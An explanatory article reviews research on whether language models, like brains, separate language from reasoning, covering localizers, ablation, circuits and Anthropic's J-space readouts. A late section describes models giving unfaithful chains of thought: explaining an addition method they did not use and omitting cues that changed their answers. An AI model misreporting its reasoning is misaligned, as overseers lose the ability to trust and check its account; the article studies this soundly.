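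The theory describes a route through the brain, so it doesn't directly define deep understanding in a machine. The nearest equivalent might be turning a description into a representation of the situation, then using that representation for something else, such as predicting what will happen or drawing the scene. Some systems are designed to do this by pairing a language model with a vision model or a program for logic. Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own. They leave open whether a machine needs separate non-linguistic parts to understand deeply. So their theory gives critics a reason to call GPT-2's understanding shallow, but it doesn't establish whether later models understand deeply.

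### Who did what to whom

A narrower test of understanding is whether a model can identify who did what to whom. Denning and colleagues compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive sentence that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). They measured how similar the sentences' activations were in four models trained only to predict words.

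People's judgements of similarity reflected who did what to whom, but the models' overall activations mostly reflected grammatical structure. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another, did reliably track these roles. The models could therefore extract this information, but it influenced their representations less than it influences people's judgements.

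In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) compared brain scans with language models' representations of the same sentences. Thirty people read 108 sentences, divided into six groups. The sentences within each group shared most of their words. One group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain's two responses were and how similar a model's two representations were, then calculated how well the two sets of similarities matched. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

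The table shows the correlations for the 918 pairs within groups, where comparing vocabulary is little help to a model. Transformers are the type of neural network used in current language models.

| Method | Match with the language network | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformers, on average | −0.045 | 0.639 |
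| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4's answers when asked to rate similarity | – | 0.838 |

Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence's meaning the way the brain does. But all the positive correlations with the brain data were weak, and even people's own ratings had almost no correlation with it. The raters presumably understood the sentences, so a poor match with these scans is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them.

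Dolan (2026) explains in *Human brains track who did what to whom* that the method that best matched the brain used GPT-4 to label each word's role. A transformer thus supplied the information that the other five transformers seemed to lack. Some of those five only convert a sentence into a list of numbers, but Llama 3, a larger language model, also matched the brain poorly in most of its layers. Fodor and colleagues state that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles.

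GPT-4's direct ratings matched people's better than any other method did. Denning and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence because a model might answer correctly by using shortcuts or templates from its training data. That is possible, but these sentences offer few shortcuts, because the researchers wrote them so that much of the difference between them is in who does what.

Success on this test is evidence of skill with language but doesn't show an ability to reason. G.S. does badly on sentences like these but reasons well, so failing such a test doesn't show an inability to reason.

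### How much fluency shows

A reader can measure how strongly fluent text suggests that a model reasons well by dividing the probability that a model that reasons well would write fluently by the probability that one that reasons badly would. In an invented example, 99 per cent of models that reason well write fluently, and so do 95 per cent of models that reason badly. The ratio is then about 1.04, so a reader who started with a 50 per cent belief that a model reasons well should raise it to only about 51 per cent after seeing its fluent prose.

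Fluent writing is stronger evidence of reasoning in people than in language models, because most adults who can write several coherent pages can also reason about what they have written. GPT-2 could already write grammatical English, but what it wrote often made little sense. The models that now solve open problems also write fluently, so fluency does little to distinguish them from models that reason badly. For the same reason, fluency is not a sign that a model has only learned to talk.

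The content of a text can be much better evidence of reasoning than its fluency. A system that can't reason is extremely unlikely to produce a correct proof of an open conjecture, and the proof would be just as good in clumsy English. A correct answer to a famous puzzle is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the solution. Mahowald and colleagues therefore recommend testing an ability with many different tasks and wordings, and checking whether models still succeed when superficial cues are gone. For instance, some models that had to judge whether one sentence implied another relied on whether the two sentences shared words. When researchers removed that cue, performance could fall to chance.

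## Do language and reasoning use different parts of a language model?

A language model that writes well and proves theorems might use the same parts for both, or it might have developed separate parts, as Mahowald and colleagues suspected it would need to. If grammar and reasoning use different parts, damage or further training could impair a model's reasoning without making its prose worse. Researchers can look for such parts with localizers and ablation.

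### From voxels to units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted the brain localizer for language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the numbers each layer passed to the next, which they call units. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all.

They then ranked the units by how reliably each one responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words, using a statistic called Welch's *t*:

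*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the unit's average activations for sentences and non-words, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. In an invented example, a unit averages 1.0 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With 240 items of each kind, *t* is 0.2 divided by 0.046, or about 4.4. The units with the highest values are the model's candidate language network.

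AlKhamissi and colleagues found language-selective units in all 18 models they examined. Much like the human language network, these units responded most strongly to sentences, less to scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to equations and computer code.

In ten of the models, the researchers set the top units to zero and tested their grammar and basic comprehension. Silencing just the top 0.125 per cent of units had a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), while silencing the same number of random units had a small one (0.1). Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1 per cent of its units were silenced, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1 per cent were.

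This experiment can't show whether reasoning survives the loss of language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails any task given in words. Researchers can test people like G.S. with digits, diagrams and gestures instead, but these models accept only text.

The researchers also tried localizers for reasoning. To find an equivalent of the multiple demand network, they compared hard and easy arithmetic problems. For theory of mind, they compared ten false-belief stories with ten stories about outdated photographs or signs, the same stories neuroscientists use. These localizers gave much weaker results. Silencing the top arithmetic units harmed mathematics more than silencing random units in only three of ten models, and the equivalent test for theory of mind showed such a difference in only four. None of the models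 had more than about 13 billion parameters, so one possibility was that specialised parts for reasoning develop only in larger models.

### Do the localized units matter for reasoning?

Larger models did not give better results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. Besides the most active units and random units, the researchers silenced the least active ones, which should matter least.

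Silencing the most active units did no more damage than silencing the control units. On one set of mathematics problems, silencing the least active units did significantly more damage than silencing the most active ones. The localizers also did not separate the two kinds of reasoning. On all three tests of theory of mind, silencing units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than silencing units from the theory of mind localizer.

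These results cast more doubt on the localizers than on the existence of specialised parts. Ten stories of each kind are very few for choosing among so many units. If none of the 131,072 units in Llama-3-8B distinguished the two kinds of story, about 130 would still pass a test at the 0.001 level by chance. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied material, since their arithmetic localizer covered only addition and subtraction. They recorded only each layer's output, so they could have missed specialised units inside the layers.

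Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used much more material. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items, using stories from earlier brain studies as examples, then localized theory of mind units in 20 models. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends, for example by recognising irony. Across 48 models, performance on theory of mind and pragmatics had a correlation of 0.68. But good models tend to be good at many things, so the researchers also tested the connection by ablation.

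Silencing the theory of mind units impaired both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than silencing an equal number of the least selective units did. Scores on tests of grammar and simple inference didn't reliably fall. This suggests that a larger localizer can find units that matter for social reasoning, and that models reuse some of these units to interpret what people mean.

The difference from the controls was small, however. Silencing the theory of mind units reduced theory of mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, 0.06 more than silencing the control units did. Only three of the eight localizers had a larger effect than their controls, one of them marginally. Contrary to a further prediction, pragmatic reasoning did not reliably decline more than grammar and simple inference.

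It is also unclear what the units do. Silencing them had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where objects are or what state they are in. Someone who loses track of an object in a false-belief story can misjudge what its owner believes, even if they understand how beliefs work.

### Why silencing a unit can mislead

All these studies silenced units by setting their activations to zero. Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle object to this in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* A unit's activation is rarely zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. The model may then fail at a task even if it doesn't normally use that unit for the task.

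Some units also have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that AlKhamissi's localizer might have found these outliers rather than a language network. Large activations alone don't produce a high *t*, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their standard deviation by 20 and leaves *t* unchanged. But some outliers could be among the selected units for other reasons, and a small random sample would often miss them. A fairer control would use random units with activations similar in size to those of the selected units.

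A gentler method, activation patching, replaces a unit's activation with the value it would have had for a slightly different input, so the inserted value is one the model produces in normal use. For example, while a model reads "The keys on the cabinet", researchers can insert a unit's activation from "The key on the cabinet". If the model's prediction then shifts from "are" towards "is", the unit carried information about whether the subject was plural.

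Hanna and colleagues used this method to look for circuits, the smallest sets of connections in a model that are enough to do a task. They inserted activations from an altered input everywhere outside the circuit, and required the circuit to recover at least 85 per cent of the model's normal performance. This test is stricter than ablation, which can show that a part is necessary but not that the researchers have found everything the task needs.

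They found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of the made-up word "trult". Five tested functional competence, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box contains an apple.

If models had a single language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with one another and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of connections in both circuits by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task. If each circuit had 100 connections, two circuits would share about 26 connections in the first case and 20 in the second. By this measure, there was hardly any sign of a language network.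 In the brain, by contrast, the same areas respond to both grammar and word meaning.

But overlap counts every connection equally, and some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit for one task could do another:

*F* = (*c* − *a*) / (*w* − *a*)

Here *c* is the circuit's performance on the other task, *w* is the whole model's performance, and *a* is the performance when every activation comes from the altered input. *F* is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it contributes nothing.

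| Circuit from | Tested on | Median *F* |
|---|---|---|
| A formal task | Another formal task | 0.11 |
| A functional task | Another functional task | 0.14 |
| One kind of task | The other kind | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The scores are low throughout, so most circuits are poor substitutes for one another. But a statistical method that grouped tasks by which circuits could do them put all the formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when the researchers looked at individual neurons instead of connections. Two circuits can evidently share few parts and still have important ones in common, so low overlap doesn't show that they work independently.

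The answer also depends on which language tasks researchers compare. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds shared units within one area of grammar, but Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks ranged from agreement to word meanings. Models may have several specialised parts for language, while the brain has one network.

### Evidence for separate parts in larger models

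The strongest evidence for separation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

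They scored each neuron inside the layers by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the model's preference for the right answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 for one problem and 1 for the other, and raising it by 1 would increase the preference by 0.2, its score is 2 × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron that responds very differently to the two problems but has no influence on the answer scores zero. The brain-style localizers can select such a neuron because they measure only the difference in response.

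For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, while tasks from different domains shared 3.0 per cent. They then patched the neurons found with one task and tested the model on another task. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Neurons patched | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
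|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Patching reasoning neurons also lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points on average. This is a double dissociation between language and reasoning within single models. The result for social reasoning is less certain because the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

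As a demonstration, Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. They silenced a larger share of neurons, 5 per cent, to make the effects easy to see. When they silenced the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Silencing the physical reasoning neurons instead led it to wrong conclusions, written in grammatical sentences. A reader who didn't know the physics could have spotted only the grammatical errors.

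Han and colleagues found that the wording of the questions couldn't account for the groups, although problems in the same domain share vocabulary, which could make the same neurons respond to them. They also ran the procedure on GPT-2, which did nearly as well as the large models on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 had a division between language and everything else, but no clear divisions between the kinds of reasoning. Those divisions therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to solve the problems, not just on what the problems mention.

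The checks on wording covered the questions but not the answers. Han and colleagues measured neurons just before each model answered, and the answers to arithmetic problems are all numbers. Some of the neurons these tasks share may therefore only help the model produce numbers.

Their language neurons also handle only part of what "language" usually means. They help the model choose between "is" and "are", or between "gems" and "trees" as the name of a category. A model can lose them and still read a question, which AlKhamissi's models couldn't do after losing their language units. The experiment shows that reasoning can survive damage to some grammatical and word skills, but it doesn't reproduce a case like G.S.'s.

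The size of the separation depends on how many neurons researchers select. With the top 0.05 per cent, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. With the top 5 per cent, the ratio was only 1.4. So the models appear to have small groups of specialised neurons and much larger numbers of shared ones. Studies that silence 1 per cent of units may be silencing both kinds, which is another reason they could miss separate parts that exist.

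Han and colleagues suggest that separate parts develop because they keep different calculations from interfering with one another. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require deduction, a guess at people's motives and some physics at the same time. If the same neurons handled two of these skills, a change during training that improved one might damage the other. Saving energy can't be the only reason for specialisation, though it might be one in the brain, because training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons.

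We can't tell from separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic whether a model's intermediate steps take the form of words. Researchers have studied that question by ablating the J-space, a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word the model is inclined to say now or later.

### Models with separate parts by design

Some models are built with separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, known as experts. Developers mostly use this design to save computation, but it also seems a natural way to get one expert for grammar and another for mathematics.

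Routing alone doesn't show that experts have specialised in this way. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested this with Cohere's model Command A+, which uses eight of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that every token shares. When researchers disabled experts, most of the apparent modularity disappeared. This may be because experts, like brain areas, can be active during tasks that don't need them.

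Developers can also train experts for particular functions. Badr AlKhamissi and others have built a model with separate modules for abilities such as language, logic and social reasoning. According to Han and colleagues, this specialisation preserves the model's reasoning performance and makes it easier to interpret and steer. However, a clean separation doesn't seem to be necessary for reasoning, since ordinary models can also reason.

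### Comparing models with brains

Other research compares whole models with the human language network. Mahowald and colleagues note that researchers can use a model's activations to predict how the network will respond to new sentences, but don't claim that the two correspond part for part. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Language to Cognition* that language models outgrow the human language network, which is modelled better by formal competence than by functional competence. This fits the evidence from patients, because if the network doesn't do the reasoning, a model that gets better at reasoning shouldn't necessarily become more like it. GPT-2 has good grammar but reasons very poorly, which suggests that models acquire formal skills first.

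*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) examines which parts of a model's activity make these predictions possible. Eight people listened to 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers tried to predict their brain activity from patterns in a small model's activations and from surprisal, the −log *p* penalty used in training, which is higher for less expected words.

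Surprisal alone predicted activity in the frontal language areas fairly well. Predictions for the temporal areas depended more on sentence content, such as mentions of people or places. The patterns most useful for prediction also captured the most general information in the model, so the resemblance doesn't seem to depend on the model's quirks. However, a model and a brain can both respond to unexpected words without processing sentences in the same way.

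A more demanding test is to damage a model and compare its mistakes with those of patients. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. They added random noise to the parameters of LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, and had it name pictures about 37 million times under different amounts of damage. They compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia after a stroke.

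A person who sees a cat and says "dog" has chosen a word with a related meaning, while one who says "mat" has chosen a word with a similar sound. Yang and colleagues predicted that the model would match patients only on errors of meaning, because it learned which words fit which pictures but produces pieces of written text and never has to assemble the sounds of a word. For each type of response, they checked whether the pictures that most often led to it in patients also did so in the model.

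Six of the eight types, including correct answers and errors of meaning, matched to some extent, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The other two, real words that sound like the right one (0.11) and made-up words unrelated to it (0.08), showed no statistically significant correlation, as the researchers had expected. This difference supports the view that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in partly separate steps.

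The boundary between meaning and sound is less clear than this suggests. Made-up words that resemble the right word are also defined by their sound, but they did match. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about them, because such errors might begin while a person is still choosing a word.

Even the best correlations account for only about a quarter of the differences between pictures. Some of the match may arise for simple reasons, such as rare objects being hard for anyone to name. That part of the match would show that the same pictures are difficult for patients and the damaged model, but not that the damage works in the same way. Naming pictures also requires little reasoning, so a damaged model could make many of the same mistakes as a person with aphasia and still be unable to find the rules that G.S. found.

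## Does a language model think in the words it writes?

A language model that needs several steps to reach an answer can write them down as a chain of thought or carry them out silently, in the activations it computes to produce a single word. Whether it thinks in words depends on the form of the silent steps, and whether it thinks in the words it writes also depends on how well the written steps match the silent ones.

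In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic describe a way to read some of the silent steps. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later, and then tested whether the model also uses these patterns to reason. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

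### How to read a silent step

Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The simplest way to read a middle layer is to multiply its list by the same table, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of the model, but earlier layers encode information differently, so the result there is often gibberish.

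Gurnee and colleagues therefore estimate what the remaining layers would do to the list. They use a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that raising one number in a middle layer by 0.01 raises one number in the final layer by 0.02 and lowers another by 0.01. The corresponding entries in the Jacobian are 2 and −1. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 short passages of ordinary text and averaged them:

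*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(middle layer, position *t*)

The average covers all the passages, every position *t*, and every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. Including later positions allows the method to pick up words that the model isn't about to produce but might produce in a while. Each layer has its own *J*. To read a layer's list, the researchers calculate:

readout = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

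Here "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard size, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top words in the readout are those that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

The averaging matters because a pattern can have effects that are specific to one text. With the prompt "Answer A if the animal is a spider", activity that represents a spider will make the letter A more likely. In a thousand unrelated passages, it will mostly make words such as "spider" more likely, so the average keeps the link to those words and loses the link to A.

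The same calculation gives each word its own pattern in each layer. The J-space consists of the activity that researchers can reconstruct by adding a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few mostly show the next word, so the silent steps appear in the layers between.

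The method also works to some extent on much smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies it to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears in the readout at layer 21 of 34 and ranks first for the next three layers, then "legs" and "claws" replace it.

### Turning a spider into an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a word in a readout plays a part in the model's answer or is only a by-product. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in the readout but in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the "spider" pattern and the "ant" pattern the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model now answered 6.

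They did the same with 50 two-step questions. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54 per cent of the time.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier than swapping "8" for "6", by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" pattern simply contained a trace of the number 8, swapping it could change the answer without changing any reasoning, but both swaps should then work in the same layers.

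Gurnee and colleagues also estimated the hidden step without using the Jacobian, by averaging the model's activity over many prompts that implied the same concept. They split each estimate into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped the J-space from changing in response.

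Anthropic invited the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. His *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports mixed results from replicating it on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step, so the tests didn't show that Qwen used that step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the patterns for "France" and "Paris" share a general Frenchness, a model could combine that with "capital city" to get the answer without identifying the country. The experiments with arithmetic and poetry also failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in the replication.

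Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, partly because of a poetry experiment. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to end the next line with "fight", and the word appeared in the readout before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

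Claude can also use a single pattern to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of 48 with number words, and 76 of 192 overall. The failure with numbers is odd, because when Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout shows 21, then 42, then 49. Claude may handle small numbers partly outside the J-space, or its internal patterns for them may not match the ones the method assigns to number words.

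### Writing Spanish and answering French

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish that never named the language. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a question or instruction about the passage.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
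| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readout for every kind of task, but only some of the tasks depended on it. The model must therefore have had enough other information about the language, outside the J-space, to write Spanish and notice French. In this case, the model's excellent Spanish was not evidence that it could correctly name the language it was writing.

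An experiment with line lengths gave a similar result. When Claude continues a text with lines of roughly equal length, it has to keep track of how many characters it has used. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did so, but they did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were, or asked only for the first letter of that number. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed one model answer from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S, but didn't change where the model broke the line.

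### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word patterns at every token, across a range of middle layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was likely to produce next, so that the removal would disrupt hidden steps rather than just block the answer. At most points in ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less than in two-step questions. The table shows the results on fourteen tasks when the removal covered the widest range of layers.

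| Effect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss | Multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; extracting an answer from a passage; classifying sentiment; judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Performance well below that of the intact, smaller Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; analogies; decoding a simple cipher; trivia questions; summaries; translation; sonnets |
| Loss depended on whether the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, which held up much better with written steps than when the model answered directly |

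Accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. This looks like the human cases of good language with poor reasoning, but the tasks don't divide neatly into language and thought. Translation and summarising are language skills, and performance on both fell sharply. Scores held up on the multiple-choice exam, which tests knowledge and sometimes reasoning.

The results fit better if the tasks are divided by whether the model had to produce something that wasn't in the prompt. It did worse on tasks that required this, but could still do well on those where it mostly chose between options or copied words from a passage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. The model could indeed still pick out facts in a multiple-choice exam, but it did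 much worse on trivia questions without options.

The ablation also shows a dissociation in only one direction, since Gurnee and colleagues didn't find a set of patterns whose removal ruined fluency but spared two-step reasoning. The two-step questions may therefore have suffered only because they are harder than classifying a sentence. The Spanish experiment is better evidence against this explanation, because writing a passage in Spanish is hardly easier than naming the language, yet the model still wrote in Spanish. Han and colleagues' double dissociation between grammar and reasoning also helps to rule it out, although it involved individual neurons and narrower language skills.

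Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as between flexible and automatic processing. This distinction fits the Spanish and line-length experiments well but is harder to apply to new tasks. They suggest defining a task as automatic for a model if the task doesn't need the J-space, and they admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

### A workspace like the brain's?

The distinction between flexible and automatic processing comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work automatically and separately. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them, and people can then report it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with this workspace but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

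Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the results, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, in which they call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They point out that nobody designed Claude to have a workspace, and that the J-space is small, affects many other parts of the model, and matters more for flexible tasks than for routine ones.

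They also describe large differences. They expect the brain's workspace to use dedicated neurons with long connections and to keep information active by sending it in loops. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model, and information moves only forward through the layers while the model computes a token. The model can send information back to its earlier layers only by writing a token and then reading it.

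In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, and that nobody had shown this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then fed Claude blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, activity settled on one country or the other. This answers part of the objection, though Dehaene and Naccache still say it is unclear whether the limits on the J-space resemble those on the human workspace.

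Other reviewers are more cautious about the word "workspace". Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs*, accept that Claude can report and reason with some of its internal representations much more easily than with others, but they want more evidence that these representations form a single system. Patterns for arithmetic and for storytelling might influence the model's output largely independently of each other. The method selects patterns for their effect on future words, so it would tend to find influential patterns whether or not they belong to a single system.

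### Are the silent steps in language?

The clearest difference between people and Claude is that activity in the human language network hardly changes when logic gets harder, while the patterns that carry Claude's hidden steps each correspond to a word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that because a language model can act only by producing tokens, it may be convenient to store intermediate results in a similar form. People also act with their bodies, and their workspace can contain images and planned movements. If this explanation is right, models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the J-space.

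But part of the difference comes from the method, which starts from the model's vocabulary, so every pattern it finds has a token attached. When a hidden step is "photosynthesis", which is several tokens long, the readout shows only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental extension that gives longer words their own patterns. They used it to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" while the model worked out the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from Russian to German. Butlin and colleagues suspect that the real units are concepts, including some that have no single word, such as a dog that is acting rather than being acted on.

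The hidden words can also differ from the ones the model writes. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the readout contained the English word "big" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the patterns for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". One can describe this as thinking in English and translating, or as using a concept that both languages share and that English labels best.

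A set of words also lacks the grammar of a language. A readout that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, doesn't show how the three are related. Kean and colleagues tested theories about people reasoning in words and grammatical structure. The J-space results give some support to the idea that Claude uses word-like labels in its silent steps, but they don't support the idea that it silently composes sentences. Gurnee and colleagues say that the patterns may have a structure their method can't detect.

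Some readouts also make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether the cause is noise or a concept they fail to recognise. They can't tell whether the early layers lack this kind of content or the method fails there, and they don't know what causes information to enter the J-space. The readouts can still be useful for finding thoughts that a model hasn't written down, including in safety tests, but an empty readout doesn't show that the model had no such thoughts.

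### Writing that does the work and writing that describes it

A language model's chain of thought can be part of its reasoning, a description of reasoning it did without writing, or a mixture of both. Similarly, a person can multiply 47 by 86 on paper, using the written digits to reach the answer, or multiply them mentally and write out the steps afterward. The two pages might look identical, but a smudged digit could lead to a wrong answer only if the person was using the page to calculate.

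The ablation provides evidence that a model can reason by writing. Without its J-space, Claude still did much better at school mathematics when it wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps store information the model would otherwise have to keep internally.

Writing down steps also gets round a limit on how much a model can compute silently. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came only in the final layers. A longer calculation would run out of layers. If the model writes down 21, it can start the next step from there with all its layers available. Nanda argues that this gives models a strong incentive to write down intermediate results on the hardest tasks, but that larger models may do more of the work silently.

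A chain of thought can help a model without being readable, so readers may not learn much from it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) cites research in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as a chain of thought on some tasks. Extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, even if they are meaningless. Chains of thought that switch between languages can also help.

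A language model can give a wrong description of how it reached a right answer. A 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic examined how a model added two numbers. When asked, the model described the method children learn at school, but it had computed the sum differently. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the choice blindness experiments, in which people fluently explained choices they hadn't made. In both cases the explanation resembles what people usually say about such a task, and someone can give that kind of explanation without any access to the process behind the answer or choice.

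This example doesn't show that chains of thought are generally false, because the model gave its explanation separately from the calculation. To test a chain of thought, researchers can add a cue to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They then take the questions on which the cue changes the answer and count how often the chain of thought mentions the cue. If a cue switches 100 answers to C and 30 of the chains mention it, the other 70 leave out something that affected the result.

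These invented figures wouldn't show that the 70 chains had no effect on the model's answers. The cue might lead the model to write an argument for C, which might then lead it to choose C. To find out, researchers would have to change the written argument and see whether the answer changed. A chain that mentions the cue could still leave out other influences.

Arthur suggests that chains of thought may be unfaithful because a model's real thinking, like a person's, isn't linguistic. The evidence from brains can't establish this about models, and the J-space results point to hidden steps that are closely connected to words. But a chain of thought could be unfaithful even if the written and silent steps were of the same kind. For example, a model could silently use the word "expert" to choose an answer and then write about something else.

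### Reasoning without choosing words

If people can reason without language, models might do better without having to put every step into words. This idea has inspired several attempts to let models reason in a continuous form. Some pass the model's activations back as input instead of a written token. Another method, soft thinking, passes back a blend of possible tokens.

Instead of the list of numbers that represents a single token, the model receives a weighted average of the lists for several:

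input = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …

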